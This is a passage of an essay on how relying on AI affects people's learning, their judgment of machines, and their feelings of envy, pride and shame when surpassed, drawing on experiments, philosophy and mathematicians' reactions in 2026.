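*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in adults after about ten minutes. In the better controlled of its two experiments with fractions, people solved 11 problems with or without GPT-5, and then three more alone. Those who had used the AI got 71% of the last three right, and the others got 77%. The AI group had missed some practice, which is a likelier explanation than forgetting fractions in ten minutes, and they may also have become less willing to work at a problem. In the first experiment, they skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% for the others,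 but in the second the difference was smaller and not statistically significant.

People who said they had mainly asked for answers got 65% right, and those who had asked for hints got 76%. The people who asked for hints may have done better because they were more able or more motivated to begin with. That was probably true of the people who had the AI available and didn't use it. They got 89%, compared with 77% for people who never had it, although both groups had done the same problems unaided.

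Professionals can also learn less when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half could ask an AI assistant for help. On a 27-point quiz afterwards, the programmers with AI scored about four points lower, and they hadn't finished the tasks significantly faster. More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, and the group without AI did better at every level of experience.

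The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and found six ways the programmers used the assistant.

| What the programmers did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
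| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

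The groups are tiny and the programmers chose their own methods, so the exact scores mean little. Still, those who had the AI write code and then asked about it differed from those who simply handed over the work almost only in asking questions. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference to quiz scores. Trying to understand the code seems to be what matters.

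The experiment lasted about an hour, and nobody needed Trio for their job. People who will use a library for years have more reason to learn it, but they may also have deadlines. Telling people to practise without AI may not work. In two early trials, Shen and Tamkin told some programmers not to use AI, and between a quarter and a third of them used it anyway.

AI can also help people learn. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people. Those who received help written by ChatGPT improved by 17% in mathematics, compared with about 2% for those who received no help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with AI did better when they later worked independently. That study was retrospective and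 included only six doctors, but the result makes sense. A system that marks a polyp on the screen shows a trainee what she has just overlooked, while she still has to steer the instrument and inspect the bowel herself.

Nobody knows how much learning AI is preventing in ordinary workplaces. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that existing data show much more about how people use the skills they have than about whether they are forming new ones. A company that measures only output could see it rise for years while its junior staff learn very little.

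### Why Go players improved

In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Within about a year, other programs were also better than any human. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game. Each move was scored using KataGo, a superhuman program. If KataGo's own choice had a 55% chance of winning and the human's move had a 52% chance, the human's move scored 97 out of 100.

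The quality of play barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Players also began to leave familiar sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before the programs appeared, the first move outside a familiar sequence was on average 0.6 points worse than other moves by the same players at the same stage. Afterwards it was only 0.1 points worse, because these new moves had improved by 1.1 points and the others by 0.6. Such gains are small for a single move, but they add up over the 30 moves each player makes in the first 60.

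Memorising the programs' favourite moves probably doesn't explain all of this improvement, though some players surely memorised many of them. About 60% of the moves in the data differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too. Moves after the twentieth also improved, and by that point 99% of games had reached a sequence that no earlier game in the records contained. Players also got better at responding to opponents who had just departed from the program's choice.

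The study has no comparison group of professionals who lacked access to the programs, and the data don't show who studied with them. A program used to judge moves may also favour those that lead to positions programs play well. However, it is unlikely that professionals improved so suddenly in those years for an unrelated reason.

Go players had to play alone, so a program could help them only by teaching them something. This is only part of the explanation, because the Turkish students also took their exams alone, and the results counted towards their grades. But their practice scores counted too, so copying an answer could help their grades at once, whereas a professional gains nothing just by getting the right move from a program while studying. The students also didn't notice how little they had learned. A player who has memorised moves without understanding them is likely to find out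 at his next tournament. Professionals already knew enough to ask a program useful questions, such as what would happen if they played the move they had always preferred. Lee said that AlphaGo had made him realise he "must study Go more".

Our doctor's incentives are different. The hospital wants correct diagnoses and doesn't mind whether they come from her or the system. Nobody makes her work without the system, so if she is getting worse at diagnosing on her own, she may never find out.

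### Losing the ability to judge the machine

Deference can weaken the ability a person needs to know when to defer. Our doctor could improve on the system by overriding it whenever she felt very sure, as long as she was right about 97% of those patients. After some years of following it, she may feel just as sure but be right about only 88% of such patients, and overriding it will then do more harm than good. If she realises this, she should stop overriding it, but then she will get even less practice and her judgment will probably decline further. Each step is reasonable, but they leave her unable to contribute anything of her own.

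She will also be slower to notice if the system breaks. Suppose she writes down her own diagnosis for every patient before she sees the system's, and that there are two possible diagnoses and their errors are independent. If an update reduces the system's accuracy, she will disagree with it more often. The increase is

rise in disagreement = fall in the system's accuracy × (2 × her accuracy − 1)

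If the system's accuracy drops from 90% to 50% and she is right 70% of the time, their rate of disagreement rises by 16 percentage points, from 34% to 50%. If her own accuracy has fallen to 55%, it rises by only 4 points, from 46% to 50%. To have a 90% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, she would need about 80 patients in the first case and about 1,300 in the second. At 20 patients a day, that would take four days in the first case and three months in the second. If she did no better than chance, she would never notice, because the rate would be 50% both before and after the drop.

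Some evidence supports parts of this loop. Casner and colleagues secretly introduced faults into the pilots' instruments and switched off the warnings that would normally identify them. When an altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong. But only 11 checked the other altimeters, which were working, and 12 followed the faulty one until they were more than 300 feet from the right altitude. When all the airspeed readings failed together, 15 of the 16 let the aircraft slow down until the stall warning went off. Pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling readings did no better, perhaps because their training covers only a few familiar faults. These errors resemble automation bias, but the pilots knew something was wrong and many still couldn't work out what to do.

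The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study showed a similar weakness. Those who had used AI were worst at finding errors, a skill they would need to check its code. None of these experiments followed people through the whole loop, from heavy reliance to weaker judgment to even heavier reliance, so the loop is plausible but not established.

A hospital can also break the loop without relying on the doctor's judgment. If it waits for the confirmed diagnoses of 12 patients and raises the alarm when the system was wrong about at least four of them, it will detect the drop to 50% accuracy about 93% of the time, with a false alarm rate below 3%. That is far more efficient than comparing the system's answers with the doctor's. But someone has to confirm the diagnoses, and if the pathologists who examine the biopsies have begun to defer to a similar system, their confirmations may repeat its errors.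 An audit like this also measures only the system's average accuracy, so it doesn't help a patient whose diagnosis is wrong today.

### Which skills are worth keeping

Safety is a reason to keep a skill only if people could use it when the machine fails and nothing else would do the job better. Bainbridge thought an operation that is cheap to stop should shut down automatically. If an operation can go wrong within seconds, the response also has to be automatic, because no human will react in time. Human skill matters most between these two cases, as with an aircraft that can't stop in mid-air but will usually keep flying for a few minutes while the pilot works out what has happened.

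Practice can also cause more errors than it prevents. Suppose the doctor keeps up her skill by diagnosing ten patients in every hundred without the system. She is right 70% of the time and the system is right 90% of the time, so this causes an average of two extra wrong diagnoses per hundred patients. Suppose also that the system is out of service for one patient in a hundred, and that without practice she would be right only 55% of the time. Her practice then prevents an average of 0.15 wrong diagnoses per hundred patients, about one-thirteenth of the number it causes.

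Instead of working without the system, a doctor who wants to keep her skills would do better to practise on old cases with known outcomes, as pilots practise in simulators, or to make her own diagnosis before she looks at the system's. The second method takes time, and people who commit to an answer tend to give advice too little weight, but it puts patients at less risk than leaving the system out. Neither method can prepare her for every fault, because nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore recommended training operators in general strategies instead of fixed responses. Bainbridge also noted that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice on the job.

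People often learn to supervise work by doing it, which makes it difficult to hand routine work to a machine and preserve only the skills needed to supervise it. Shen and Tamkin suggest that programmers will need to read code, find errors and understand the concepts behind it more than they need to remember the exact form of commands. But programmers without AI got better at finding errors because they had to fix their own. According to Bainbridge, this kind of knowledge develops only through use, with feedback on whether it worked. Programmers who asked the AI only about concepts also did well, so learners may not have to do all the work themselves, as long as they do the parts that make them think.

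Safety becomes a weaker reason to keep a skill as machines improve and as other ways of checking them appear. A mathematician doesn't need to be able to find a proof, or even follow it, to know that Lean has checked it. If the diagnostic system became almost perfectly reliable and a second, independent system caught most of its remaining errors, patients might gain nothing from their doctor's ability to diagnose.

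People may still want to keep a skill after a machine takes over the work. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She didn't report why, but she thought the case raised the question of how much skill matters to the person who has it. An operator who has kept his skill knows he could cope with an emergency. Without it, his job is both boring and very responsible, which she considered one of the worst combinations. Skill is also a large part of a worker's status among his colleagues and outside work, and she noted that deskilled workers sometimes insist on high pay as the last sign of a status the job no longer justifies.

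These are good reasons to care about skill, but they concern its effects on confidence, interest and rank. A hospital could provide some of those in other ways, such as giving the doctor more varied work. Someone who values the skill for its own sake wants to read a patient's symptoms well, even if nobody admires her and a machine could do it faster. Professional Go shows that people will work very hard at a skill even when a machine is the practical way to find the best move. Whether an achievement is worth less when a machine does better is a separate question.

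The two kinds of reason justify different demands on other people. If patients would be safer with a doctor who can work without AI, the hospital should pay for her to practice doing so and can require it of her. If the skill is valuable mainly to her, she has good reason to practice on old cases in the evenings, but she can't ask patients to accept worse diagnoses so that she can keep her skill.

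## Comparison and envy when the machine does better

A doctor could keep all of her skill at diagnosis and still mind that a machine is better at it. People judge how good they are partly by comparing themselves with others, and someone pleased with her own work may stop being pleased when she sees a colleague's better work. Whether a machine's success hurts in the same way depends on why other people's success hurts.

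### Closeness, relevance and envy

The social psychologist Abraham Tesser proposed an influential answer in the 1980s. In his self-evaluation maintenance model, another person's success can make you feel either better or worse about yourself. Suppose our doctor's sister wins a chess tournament. The doctor doesn't play chess, so she is proud and tells everyone at work. If her sister is also a doctor and wins a prize for diagnosis, our doctor may still be proud but will probably feel worse about her own abilities. Tesser called the first effect reflection and the second comparison.

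In the model, the effect depends on how well the other person does, how close she is to you, and how much the activity matters to your self-image. Closeness includes family ties, friendship, and similarity in things like age and training. Greater closeness strengthens both the pride and the pain, and how much the activity matters to you determines which you mostly feel. If a stranger in another country had won either prize, the doctor would hardly have cared.

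She can relieve the pain by changing any of the three. She could see less of her sister, decide that diagnosis isn't the important part of medicine, or close the gap, either by studying harder or by getting in her sister's way.

Philosophers noticed long before Tesser that people envy those who resemble them. Aristotle thought we envy people who are near us in time, place, age or reputation, and quoted the saying "potter against potter". Hume observed in his *Treatise of Human Nature* that a common soldier envies his sergeant more than his general. In *Varieties of Envy*, the philosopher Sara Protasi defines envy so that people feel it only toward those who are similar to them, and only over something that matters to their sense of identity.

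Similarity matters partly because you can learn something about yourself from a similar person's success. If a colleague with the same training catches a disease that you missed, you could probably have caught it too. A general's victories aren't evidence that a private has failed at anything. People tend to admire those who are far above them, and admiration is pleasant. Kierkegaard called admiration "happy self-surrender" and envy "unhappy self-assertion".

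Protasi distinguishes four kinds of envy by whether the envier cares more about the good itself or about the other person having it, and by whether the envier thinks she can get it.

| | Thinks she can get it | Thinks she can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Cares more about the good** | Emulative envy: tries to improve | Inert envy: despairs, and may make unkind remarks |
| **Cares more about the rival's having it** | Aggressive envy: tries to take it away | Spiteful envy: tries to spoil it |

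Protasi's example of emulative envy is Emma, a graduate student who envies her supervisor's talent for philosophy and works hard to become as good. Her example of inert envy is Indrani, who can't have children and envies a pregnant friend. Indrani congratulates her friend but keeps remarking, sympathetically, on how tired she looks. A doctor who resents a colleague's position as head of department might campaign to replace him, which would be aggressive envy. If she had no chance of getting the job, she might spread rumours to make him lose it, which would be spiteful envy.

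Emma's envy is benign, a kind that some philosophers don't count as envy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why her supervisor's superiority should hurt her if all she wants is to be good at philosophy. One test of whether someone minds being beaten is how she would feel if her rival lost the advantage. Protasi thinks Emma would get no satisfaction if a brain injury destroyed her supervisor's talent. Someone who did mind would feel at least a little relief, even if she was ashamed of it.

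The same test works for machines. If the hospital lets its licence for the diagnostic system expire, a doctor who only wanted to be good at diagnosis has no reason to be relieved, and may have lost a useful teacher. A doctor who is relieved may have minded being worse than the system, though she may also have been worried about her job.

Tesser's model and Protasi's definition both suggest that people will envy a machine less than they would an equally good colleague. The system isn't our doctor's former classmate or a rival for her promotion, and its success is poor evidence that she should have done better. If it is far ahead of her, she will probably envy it even less, as a soldier envies his general less than his sergeant. If she envies it anyway, her envy will probably be inert or spiteful, because she can neither match its ability nor take it away. She will probably also feel little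 pride in its successes, because distance weakens reflection as well as comparison.

This prediction could fail for two reasons. The machine does the work she trained for, so its performance is highly relevant to her. It may also seem similar to her, especially if it discusses cases the way a colleague would.

### Losing a job to a robot

The best evidence for the prediction comes from *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement* (Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni, 2019). In one set of studies, people read about a company planning to replace its employees with either new employees or robots. Reynolds (2019), in *People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers*, reports that 67% of those who imagined they were observers preferred human replacements, compared with only 40% of those who imagined losing their own jobs. People who imagined losing their jobs also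 expected to feel less sad, frustrated or angry if a robot replaced them than if a person did, whereas observers had the opposite reaction.

An observer may prefer human replacements because he wants people to have jobs. That could explain the 67%, but not why most people preferred a robot when their own job was at stake. Granulo and colleagues found that replacement by a machine threatened people's self-worth less than replacement by another person. According to the Technical University of Munich's summary, *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019), the project included 11 studies and surveys with more than 2,000 people, and the effects also appeared among people who had recently lost their jobs.

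People saw robots as a greater threat to their economic future, however. The Rotterdam School of Management quotes the explanation that people can hope to catch up with another worker, but realise that a robot's advantage may be permanent, which would make their skills obsolete. A machine's distance from people may therefore make it both less humiliating and more frightening. Boston University's *Do people prefer being replaced by a robot* (2019) adds that the threat to self-worth was consistently stronger than the economic worry, which is why most people chose the robot.

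These scenarios were about replacement, and a company can replace a worker with a robot that is merely cheaper, so they are weaker evidence about how it feels to work beside a machine that is better than you. But people also seem to compete less fiercely with machines in other settings. Asbach (2024), in *Do I want to work with this AI?*, cites earlier research in which people made lower bids against computers than against other people. In *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual* (2026), a study of physical activity, participants said that comparing themselves with an AI exercise partner was gentler than with a person. Some used its progress to set their own daily goals, but they found it hard to see the AI as a real competitor. They were more likely to find the partner similar to themselves when the researchers had made it more humanlike, so workers might envy software more if a company made it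 more like a colleague.

### Losing to a machine at poker

Losing to a machine can still change how people feel about it. Asbach, Graf-Vlachy and colleagues (2025), in *Can Superior AI Performance in Unrelated Tasks Reduce People’s Willingness to Collaborate*, asked 797 people to imagine they had just played in a poker tournament. Some read that an opponent had done better than them, and others that the opponent had done equally well. The opponent was a human for half of each group and an AI for the other half. Everyone then said how willing they would be to work with this opponent on an unrelated task.

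People were less willing to work with an AI that had beaten them than with one that had only matched them. They also trusted its goodwill, integrity and even competence less. HIIG's *Emotionless competition at work* (2025), an article by one of the researchers, attributes this to envy, self-doubt and threatened self-esteem. Following Tesser, it suggests that people withdraw from a machine that has outdone them, as they do from a person.

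The experiment tested whether trust could explain the result, but the link to envy comes from earlier research on people. The loss of trust also has less emotional explanations. Good poker players bluff, so someone might reasonably wonder whether an AI that wins is honest. They might also suspect that a program that excels at poker is too specialised to help with anything else. Poker is also an odd way to test Tesser's model, because it probably isn't central to most people's identity. It would be more informative to give participants a cooperative task they care about and ask them directly about envy.

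Participants also preferred the AI to the human whether or not they had lost, so even if losing made the AI a less attractive partner, they still preferred it to a human who had beaten them. This is roughly consistent with people envying machines a little and other people more, but a general preference for AI could also explain it. The experiment had no AI that did worse than the participant, so it can't show whether people like an AI best when they can beat it.

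Losing can also make people try harder. In two other experiments, psychologists led participants to believe that an artificial agent had done better or worse than they had, on a test of suppressing automatic responses in one experiment and an intelligence test in the other. Those who thought they had lost did better afterwards, as long as they didn't feel threatened by the agent or uncomfortable with it. In Protasi's terms this looks more like emulative envy than spite, but a person can treat a score as a target without envying the agent that set it.

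*Comparing Human Ability with Generative AI* (Wang, Liu and Huang, 2026) surveyed 507 journalism and communication students in China, whose future work overlaps with what AI does, and interviewed 20 in more depth. Students who compared their own abilities with AI more often were more anxious about losing future jobs to it, but also more motivated to learn to use it. The survey can't show that comparison caused either, since anxious students may look for comparisons. It does suggest that people quite readily compare themselves with machines that can do their coursework.

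### Work people think they could beat

In the cases so far, the machine has been at least as good as the person. But people's feelings depend on how good they believe the machine is, and that belief may be wrong. In each comparison in *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?* (2025), Reich and Teeny showed people the same piece of creative work, but told some that an AI had made it and others that another survey participant had. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how confident they were that they could do better.

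People were more confident that they could make something better when they thought a work was by an AI than when they thought it was by another participant. Their average confidence was 3.71 against 3.24 for a joke, 4.07 against 3.00 for a drawing, 5.00 against 3.90 for a short story, and 3.74 against 2.91 for a poem, which was actually by Robert Frost.

This extra confidence made people more willing to write a story themselves. Of those who thought an AI had written the story they read, 23.5% were willing, compared with 14.5% of the others. In another experiment, people wrote a caption for a cartoon after seeing one supposedly by an AI or a person. Those who had seen the "AI" caption thought their own was funnier than the others thought theirs was, but three judges who didn't know who had seen which caption found no difference in how funny the two groups' captions were.

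Reich and Teeny attribute this to people's low opinion of AI's creativity. When the work was a factual paragraph about rain, people thought AI and human authors were about equally able, and the label didn't affect their confidence. In two further experiments, participants were less confident about their own creativity if the researchers had described the AI as emotionally deep or authentic. The same descriptions had a similar effect when the author was human.

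People didn't think AI was better than the human author in any of the main comparisons, so the results don't show that a superior machine makes people more confident. The effect might reverse if people came to believe that an AI wrote better stories than they ever could. Reich and Teeny collected their data between June 2024 and February 2025, and opinions of AI may have changed since then. But people thought less of the AI's ability even when its work was identical to a human's, so a low opinion of AI could persist after the evidence no longer supports it.

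### Keeping a place among colleagues

A machine can threaten a person's standing even if she never compares herself with it. Suppose our doctor is the best diagnostician in her department, right 80% of the time while her colleagues are right 70%. The hospital introduces a system that is right 90% of the time, and all the doctors follow it. She becomes 10 points more accurate but loses her 10-point lead. Her patients are better off, but nobody has a reason to ask for her in particular anymore.

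SimanTov-Nachlieli (2024), in *More to Lose*, tested whether people in this position would oppose such a system. In the first of five studies, 209 students guessed people's weights from photographs and were told, at random, that they had done either very well or about average compared with others. They then learned that everyone might get help from an excellent AI in the second round. About 24% of those who thought they ranked high voted against the AI, compared with 11% of those who thought they were average.

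The later studies recruited employees in the United States, and participants in all five studies rated their support for bringing in the AI from 1 to 7.

| Study | Ranked high | Ranked average |
|---|---|---|
| 209 students guessing weights | 4.92 | 5.39 |
| 810 employees guessing weights | 5.33 | 5.81 |
| 395 employees guessing weights, with bonuses for performance | 5.18 | 5.94 |
| 619 employees thinking of a task from their own jobs | 5.15 | 5.39 |
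| 892 employees imagining they were programmers: | | |
| – if the AI would change rankings | 5.48 | 5.82 |
| – if it would leave rankings alone | 5.91 | 5.62 |

The reason was only partly that people who think they are good see no need for help. The second study separately varied what people were told about their accuracy and their rank. Some heard that they were right 80% of the time and others 60%, while the AI was right about 90% of the time. Being told that they ranked high reduced support for the AI about twice as much as being told that they were 80% accurate. These participants also had a reason to want the AI, because the researcher had said that a bonus might depend on everyone's combined accuracy.

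In the third and fourth studies, people who ranked high were more worried about losing their standing, and this worry accounted for about as much of their opposition as confidence in their own ability did. Some students in the first study had been frank about this worry, including one who wrote, "I don't want the bad ones to be good."

The fifth study provides the best evidence because it directly changed the threat to people's rank. When participants learned that the AI would benefit everyone equally, those who ranked high supported it more than the others. If they had simply disliked a machine that was better than they were, this assurance shouldn't have helped, since the machine was just as good in both cases.

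The effects were small, with rank explaining at most about 5% of the variation in people's attitudes. Most participants supported the AI whatever their rank. SimanTov-Nachlieli points out that real jobs have higher stakes, so the effect may be larger there. The worry is also realistic, because earlier studies found that AI tends to help weaker workers more than stronger ones. This worry may partly explain why experts are especially prone to algorithm aversion.

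The high-ranking employee feels more like a champion whose training method anyone can now buy. This isn't envy of the machine, and it isn't quite envy of colleagues, since the employee is still ahead of them.

The experiments conflict less than they seem to. A worker who loses his job to a robot feels less humiliated than if he had lost it to a person, because he doesn't see the robot as someone like himself. Someone reading a poem she thinks is by an AI does compare herself with the machine, but she thinks it is a poor poet. The best diagnostician in a department may feel no rivalry with the system and still oppose it because it threatens her standing among the doctors. Only the poker players seem to have held an AI's superiority against it, and it isn't clear that envy was the reason. One person could feel superior to a system's jokes, untroubled by its diagnoses, and alarmed that the new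 intern can use it too.

### Colleagues who use AI well

The similarity condition suggests that the intern may be easier to envy than the software. He works in the same department and wants the same promotions, and the doctor could have had the same advantage. She may also think that his success isn't really his. *Inspired or entitled?* (Wang, 2026) cites earlier findings that people tend to see colleagues who visibly use AI as less hardworking or less competent, and may help them less.

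This second thought may make an AI-assisted colleague less threatening than an unassisted one. TUM's summary reports that losing a job to another person threatened people's self-worth less if that person relied on technology such as AI. Asbach found something similar in an auction experiment with 613 people, who bid against a human opponent with no help, help from another person, or help from an AI. Participants went further past a limit they were supposed to keep to, just to beat the opponent, when the opponent had no help. Whether the help came from a person or an AI made no difference, even when the AI was humanlike. Perhaps losing reflects less on you when your opponent has help of either kind.

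But someone who discounts a colleague's achievement can still envy the rewards. If the hospital promotes the intern because his diagnoses are better, our doctor can tell herself that the software deserves the credit and still envy him the promotion. She may even envy him more, because she thinks he did nothing to earn it.

Wang studied how people respond to a colleague who gets good results with AI, using an experiment with 240 full-time employees and a field study of 360 employees and their supervisors. The response depended on whether the two relied on each other's work. When they did, employees were more likely to ask how the colleague had done it, and their performance improved. When they worked separately, employees were more likely to feel entitled to the same rewards whether or not they had produced comparable results, and their performance suffered.

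Tesser's model can explain this difference. The intern's success is partly our doctor's own if his accurate diagnoses make her treatments work better, but it only makes her look worse if he is just another doctor down the corridor. Protasi's distinctions also help explain it. Most people can acquire skill with AI, so a colleague's skill is a natural object of emulative envy, unlike the machine's own ability.

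Entitlement, however, differs from envy because it includes a claim about what one deserves, which brings it closer to resentment. Sometimes the claim is fair. If the hospital gave the intern a better system than the other doctors had and then promoted him for his results, they would have a real complaint against the hospital, even if envy made them notice it.

### A superior at everything

The experiments mostly examined short encounters with a machine that was good at one thing. Reich and Teeny's usually took between one and three minutes, and SimanTov-Nachlieli's weight-guessing studies with employees took about five. SimanTov-Nachlieli measured what people thought of an AI before they had used it. A five-minute study would not show whether a doctor who worked every day for twenty years with a machine that diagnosed better than she did would stop noticing its superiority after a month,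 or mind it more each time it corrected her.

The number of things the machine does better also matters. Someone who loses to an AI at poker can decide that poker isn't important. Robert Nozick thought that people protect their self-esteem in much this way, by finding other things to be good at. Our doctor could decide that what matters is explaining a diagnosis kindly, or choosing what to research. If AI systems became better at those as well, she would have to keep finding other things to be good at, and she might run out. Tesser's model would then predict lasting pain, if she still saw the machine as close enough to compare herself with.

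But someone outperformed by a machine might not feel worse about herself. Hume's soldier doesn't feel worse about himself for every skill in which his general exceeds him. People might likewise stop comparing themselves with a machine that was better than everyone at everything, and compete with one another as before. Professional Go players still care about beating each other, but they play without help from programs, so they can find out which of them is better. Two doctors who follow the same AI system may no longer be able to find that out.

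Depending on a superior is also different from losing to one. Our doctor needs the system to be right because her patients suffer when it is wrong. Wang's results suggest that this dependence could make the system's success easier to accept, but the employees in that research were learning from colleagues whose methods they could copy. Someone who depends on a machine she can't understand or catch up with benefits from its success but can't expect to gain its ability. Protasi would expect any envy she felt to be inert, the kind most like despair.

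To find out, researchers would have to follow people for years in jobs where a machine was better at most of the work. They would also have to measure envy of the machine separately from fear of unemployment and rivalry with colleagues, since all three can make someone want the machine gone. Mathematicians may be among the first people they could study, but machines have only very recently begun to outdo them at so much of their work.

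## Pride, shame and self-respect after being surpassed

A doctor who doesn't envy her diagnostic system may still notice that she no longer takes much pleasure in having been right. This is a loss of pride, and whether a machine's success should cause it depends on what pride requires.

### What pride needs

In *Limitations of this system*, a section of his *Treatise*, Hume compares the guests at a feast with their host. Everyone at the table can enjoy the food, but normally only the host is proud of it. (Some people do boast of grand dinners they merely attended, but Hume thinks they give too much weight to a small connection.) We can take joy in something only slightly related to us, but pride requires a close relation, and the good thing must also be ours alone or shared with few others. A man who recovers his health after a long illness is delighted, but he doesn't boast of being healthy,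 because so many other people are too.

Hume explains this by saying that pride, unlike joy, is about oneself as well as the good thing. If the thing turns out to be ordinary, the proud person suffers two unflattering comparisons instead of one. Hume adds that other people must be able to see the good thing. He says it must also last, because we look ahead to the end of anything temporary and value it less in the meantime.

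Our doctor's skill is still hers, and her colleagues can still see it. But a correct diagnosis is no longer rare, since anyone with the software can get one. She could instead take pride in something the software does badly, such as noticing that a patient is lying about his drinking. But if she expects the next version to do that well too, Hume's account implies that her pride will be weaker now.

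Robert Nozick thought comparison mattered even more. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* he imagines a man in an isolated mountain village who can sink 15 jump shots in 150 tries. Everyone else in the village can sink only one, so they all think he is very good, until the basketball star Jerry West turns up. Nozick's other example is a mathematician who works hard, occasionally has an interesting conjecture, and sometimes proves a nice theorem. Then he meets a group of "whizzes" who quickly settle his conjectures and come up with much deeper theorems of their own. Both men decide they weren't very good after all.

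Nozick argues that we have no standard for doing something well apart from how well others do it or could do it. Trotsky predicted that under communism the average person would rise to the level of Aristotle or Goethe. Nozick replies that people would then get no more self-esteem from being at that level than we get from being able to talk.

This is too strong. A mathematician who finds a valid proof has met a standard that doesn't depend on how well anyone else does, and the villager can try to sink 20 shots next year. Nozick allows for exceptions in a footnote. He says it makes sense to want to be as wise as possible but bizarre to want to be the wisest person alive, and that the most important things may be like wisdom in this way. Sprinters don't seem to mind that cars are faster than they are, and Nozick says that people compare themselves with "similar beings", which leaves open whether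 a machine counts as one.

Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971), which Nozick was partly answering, gives a less competitive account of self-respect. In his account, a person with self-respect is convinced that her plans are worth carrying out and confident that she can carry them out, so far as it is up to her. Activity that uses her abilities in complex ways supports that conviction, and so does appreciation from associates whom she respects in turn. Rawls thinks people enjoy complex activity more as they get better at it, which he calls the Aristotelian Principle.

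People can gain self-respect from belonging to a group even if they aren't good by outside standards. An amateur choir can give its members all the self-respect they need, even if a professional would think they sing badly, as long as the music challenges them and they value one another's singing. Rawls thought a society with many such groups would also have less envy, because people mostly compare themselves with others in their own group.

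Rawls regards envy as a vice, but he calls it excusable when a person has so much less than others that the difference wounds his self-respect and nobody could reasonably expect him to feel otherwise. He measures how much people have by goods such as liberty, opportunity, income and wealth. A diagnostic system has none of these, so nobody could excusably envy it in this sense, though someone might excusably envy the people who own it.

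Rawls thinks envy becomes hostile when people have lost confidence in their own worth, their way of life keeps reminding them of the gap between them and the people they envy, and they can see nothing constructive to do about it. All three conditions could be true of someone whom a machine has surpassed at her life's work, even if she has nobody in particular to envy.

### Anders's Promethean shame

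In *The Obsolescence of the Human*, published in German in 1956, the philosopher Günther Anders wrote that machines had given people a new reason to be ashamed. He called this Promethean shame, after the Titan who in Greek myth made human beings and stole fire for them. Grigenti (2016), in *Günther Anders*, defines it as the shame people feel at the embarrassingly high quality of the things they have made.

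People who feel Promethean shame compare themselves with a product and find themselves defective. They are slow, soft and mortal, and they have no spare parts. Political Theology's *Technological Totalitarianism* explains that people come to revere the qualities of their products so much that not having been designed seems a mark of inferiority. Ordinary shame usually involves the thought of being seen by someone, but according to Political Theology's *On the Soul and Its Discontents*, a person can feel Promethean shame alone. It includes a wish to be repairable and replaceable, like a machine.

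Anders had already thought about computers. Desperado Philosophy's *Promethean Shame* (2026) reproduces a passage, chosen by the writer Nicholas Carr, in which a man sees a computing machine at work for the first time and feels uneasy in his own skin because "the machine half gives him the creeps and half puts him to shame".

Promethean shame differs from envy. If the machine broke down for good, an envious man would feel better, but a man with Promethean shame would still be ashamed of being slow, soft and mortal. It also differs from the fear of losing work, which a generous pension would remove. Anders's onlooker has no job at stake, and money wouldn't change what he is.

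The shame may still be mistaken. Rawls points out that what we are ashamed of depends on what we were trying to do. People who never wanted to be musicians aren't ashamed of having no musical ability. Nobody aims to be manufactured, so a man who is ashamed of having been born is judging himself by a standard he has no reason to accept. But a mathematician who has always admired quick, deep thinking in her colleagues and wanted it for herself can't easily dismiss that standard as irrelevant when a machine seems to think better than she does. Still, she falls short only of a level that no human has reached, which seems a better reason for regret than for shame.

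Anders held that factory workers longed to overcome their bodily limits to keep up with the machinery. Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, objects that Anders blames mechanisation for this and says little about capitalism. This is a good objection, because a worker who can't keep pace with an assembly line may be less ashamed of his body than angry with the manager who set the speed. Anders was also reporting his impressions and didn't measure how many people felt this way.

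### Mathematicians in 2026

Mathematics is a good place to look for these feelings because AI overtook people there quickly and in public. In July 2026, days before the field's main congress, Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years. The counterexample was short enough to fit in a tweet. Howlett (2026) reports in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* that the prominent mathematician Terence Tao told the congress that AI had created "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices". Tao said that mathematicians should ask themselves why they do mathematics.

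On 8 September OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for a flowing liquid can break down. It was one of seven problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. In October the company released several hundred more proofs. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, which people could verify but not yet understand. The reactions below all predate the Riemann proof.

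They are also testimonies from people who chose to write about their feelings or whom journalists chose to quote. The journalist Derek Thompson wanted to talk to "one of the mourners". A mathematician who was not troubled had no reason to write an essay about it. The testimonies are therefore good evidence of the ways mathematicians have reacted, but not of how common each reaction is. Measuring that would require a survey of a representative sample, with separate questions about each kind of loss, since the same person can mourn her rank, fear for her job and be angry with a company.

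### Losing rank, and no longer being needed

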